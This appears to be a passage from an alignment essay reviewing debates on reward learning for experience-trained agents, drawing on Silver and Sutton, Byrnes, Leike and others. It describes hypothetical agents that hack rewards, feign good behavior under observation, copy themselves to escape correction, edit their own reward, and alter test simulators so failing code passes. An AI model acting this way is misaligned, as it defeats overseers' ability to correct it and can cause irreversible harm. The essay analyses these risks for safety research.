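In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the most capable future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. They argue that when people rate an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

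They propose rewards based on measured results, such as exam scores for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. A neural network would select and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal, and user feedback would fine-tune the network to "identify and correct any misalignment". This is a reward model with online relabeling. It challenges both parts of premise 5 because corrections would arrive throughout the agent's life and people would judge results. Judging results is often easier than judging plans, as when someone can tell that a cake tastes good but could not have judged the recipe.

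According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow agents down. A new drug, for example, still has to go through medical studies.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but expects the proposed safeguard to fail. He gives the example of a fitness assistant that is rewarded for the user's steps and could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. Today, developers who see such behavior switch the agent off, change the reward and train again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can plan well enough to treat the intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while people are watching and secretly copy itself to another computer.

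In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why imitation makes today's language models safer. Pretraining turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes, so the model picks up their kindness and respect for norms. An agent trained only by reinforcement learning can learn just as much about how people behave without acquiring any reason to behave that way itself.

Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with invented figures for the chance that a model writes a hard mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all further training. Pretraining thus doubles the probability about 156 times, and later training only about 8 times. But a small share of the doublings can change behavior a great deal. The later increase corresponds to about 5.7 nats, and in the teacher experiment 10 nats were enough to make the teaching noticeably worse.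 Byrnes also expects the protection from pretraining to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, and cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more often.

Byrnes restates the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). One reader objects that a language model could keep human-like goals even after extensive reinforcement learning, because it began by imitating people. Byrnes replies that a system making discoveries for centuries would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. He argues that this process would have to select for success and would dilute the influence of pretraining over time.

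No experiment has settled this disagreement. Silver and Sutton only sketch their safeguard, while Byrnes's prediction concerns agents more capable than those in any of the reward-learning experiments. Continued labeling has worked in simulators and games, where developers could always stop the agent and try again.

### Errors that later labels can and cannot fix

An error is recoverable if people can notice it, label it and retrain the agent before it does lasting harm. Almost every error in a simulator is recoverable. The paint shaker case would be too, if the user noticed the error and could still change the reward.

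Other errors do lasting harm the first time they happen. Leike and colleagues mention a robot that injures someone nearby and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. Byrnes adds actions that prevent correction, such as an agent copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward function. A new label would teach the agent that the action was wrong, but by then the harm would have occurred or the agent would be outside the developers' control.

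Even rare errors matter if they are irreversible. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 new kinds of situation, and in each there is a 0.1% chance that the reward model favors a dangerous action and the agent takes it. The chance of at least one such action is 63%. Developers can expect to correct about one error if the errors are recoverable, but lasting harm is more likely than not if they are irreversible.

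Marklund and colleagues describe how an error could turn from one kind into the other. An AI system manages the software of a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the system loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator that tests its code, so the tests still pass. Engineers could reverse both changes until a major blackout occurs, but the reward gives no sign that anything is wrong. They could forbid these two changes once they knew about them, but could not list every similar failure in advance.

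Some errors remain because people do not recognize them. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which people train an AI system on a simpler task and then use it to help judge a harder one. For example, AI assistants could help a person evaluate a novel by summarizing the plot and checking the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one stage to the next. Better judgment lets people correct more errors, but it does not prevent harm that occurs before anyone has judged the behavior.

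An agent has to avoid an irreversible error the first time it could make it. A human-like starting policy has a clear advantage here, because a robot that imitates cooks is less likely to reach for poison than one that starts with random actions. Marklund and colleagues treat random behavior as safe, which is reasonable when causing a disaster takes skill, but not when a heavy robot arm is next to a person.

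Leike and colleagues also suggest blocking dangerous actions outright. A penalty in the reward may not be enough, because the agent can accept it in return for a larger reward later. But people then have to know which actions are dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of human behavior. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take it. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks for help. If the true model of human behavior is among the plausible ones, such a policy can never take an action that people would never take, however strongly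 it is optimized. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.
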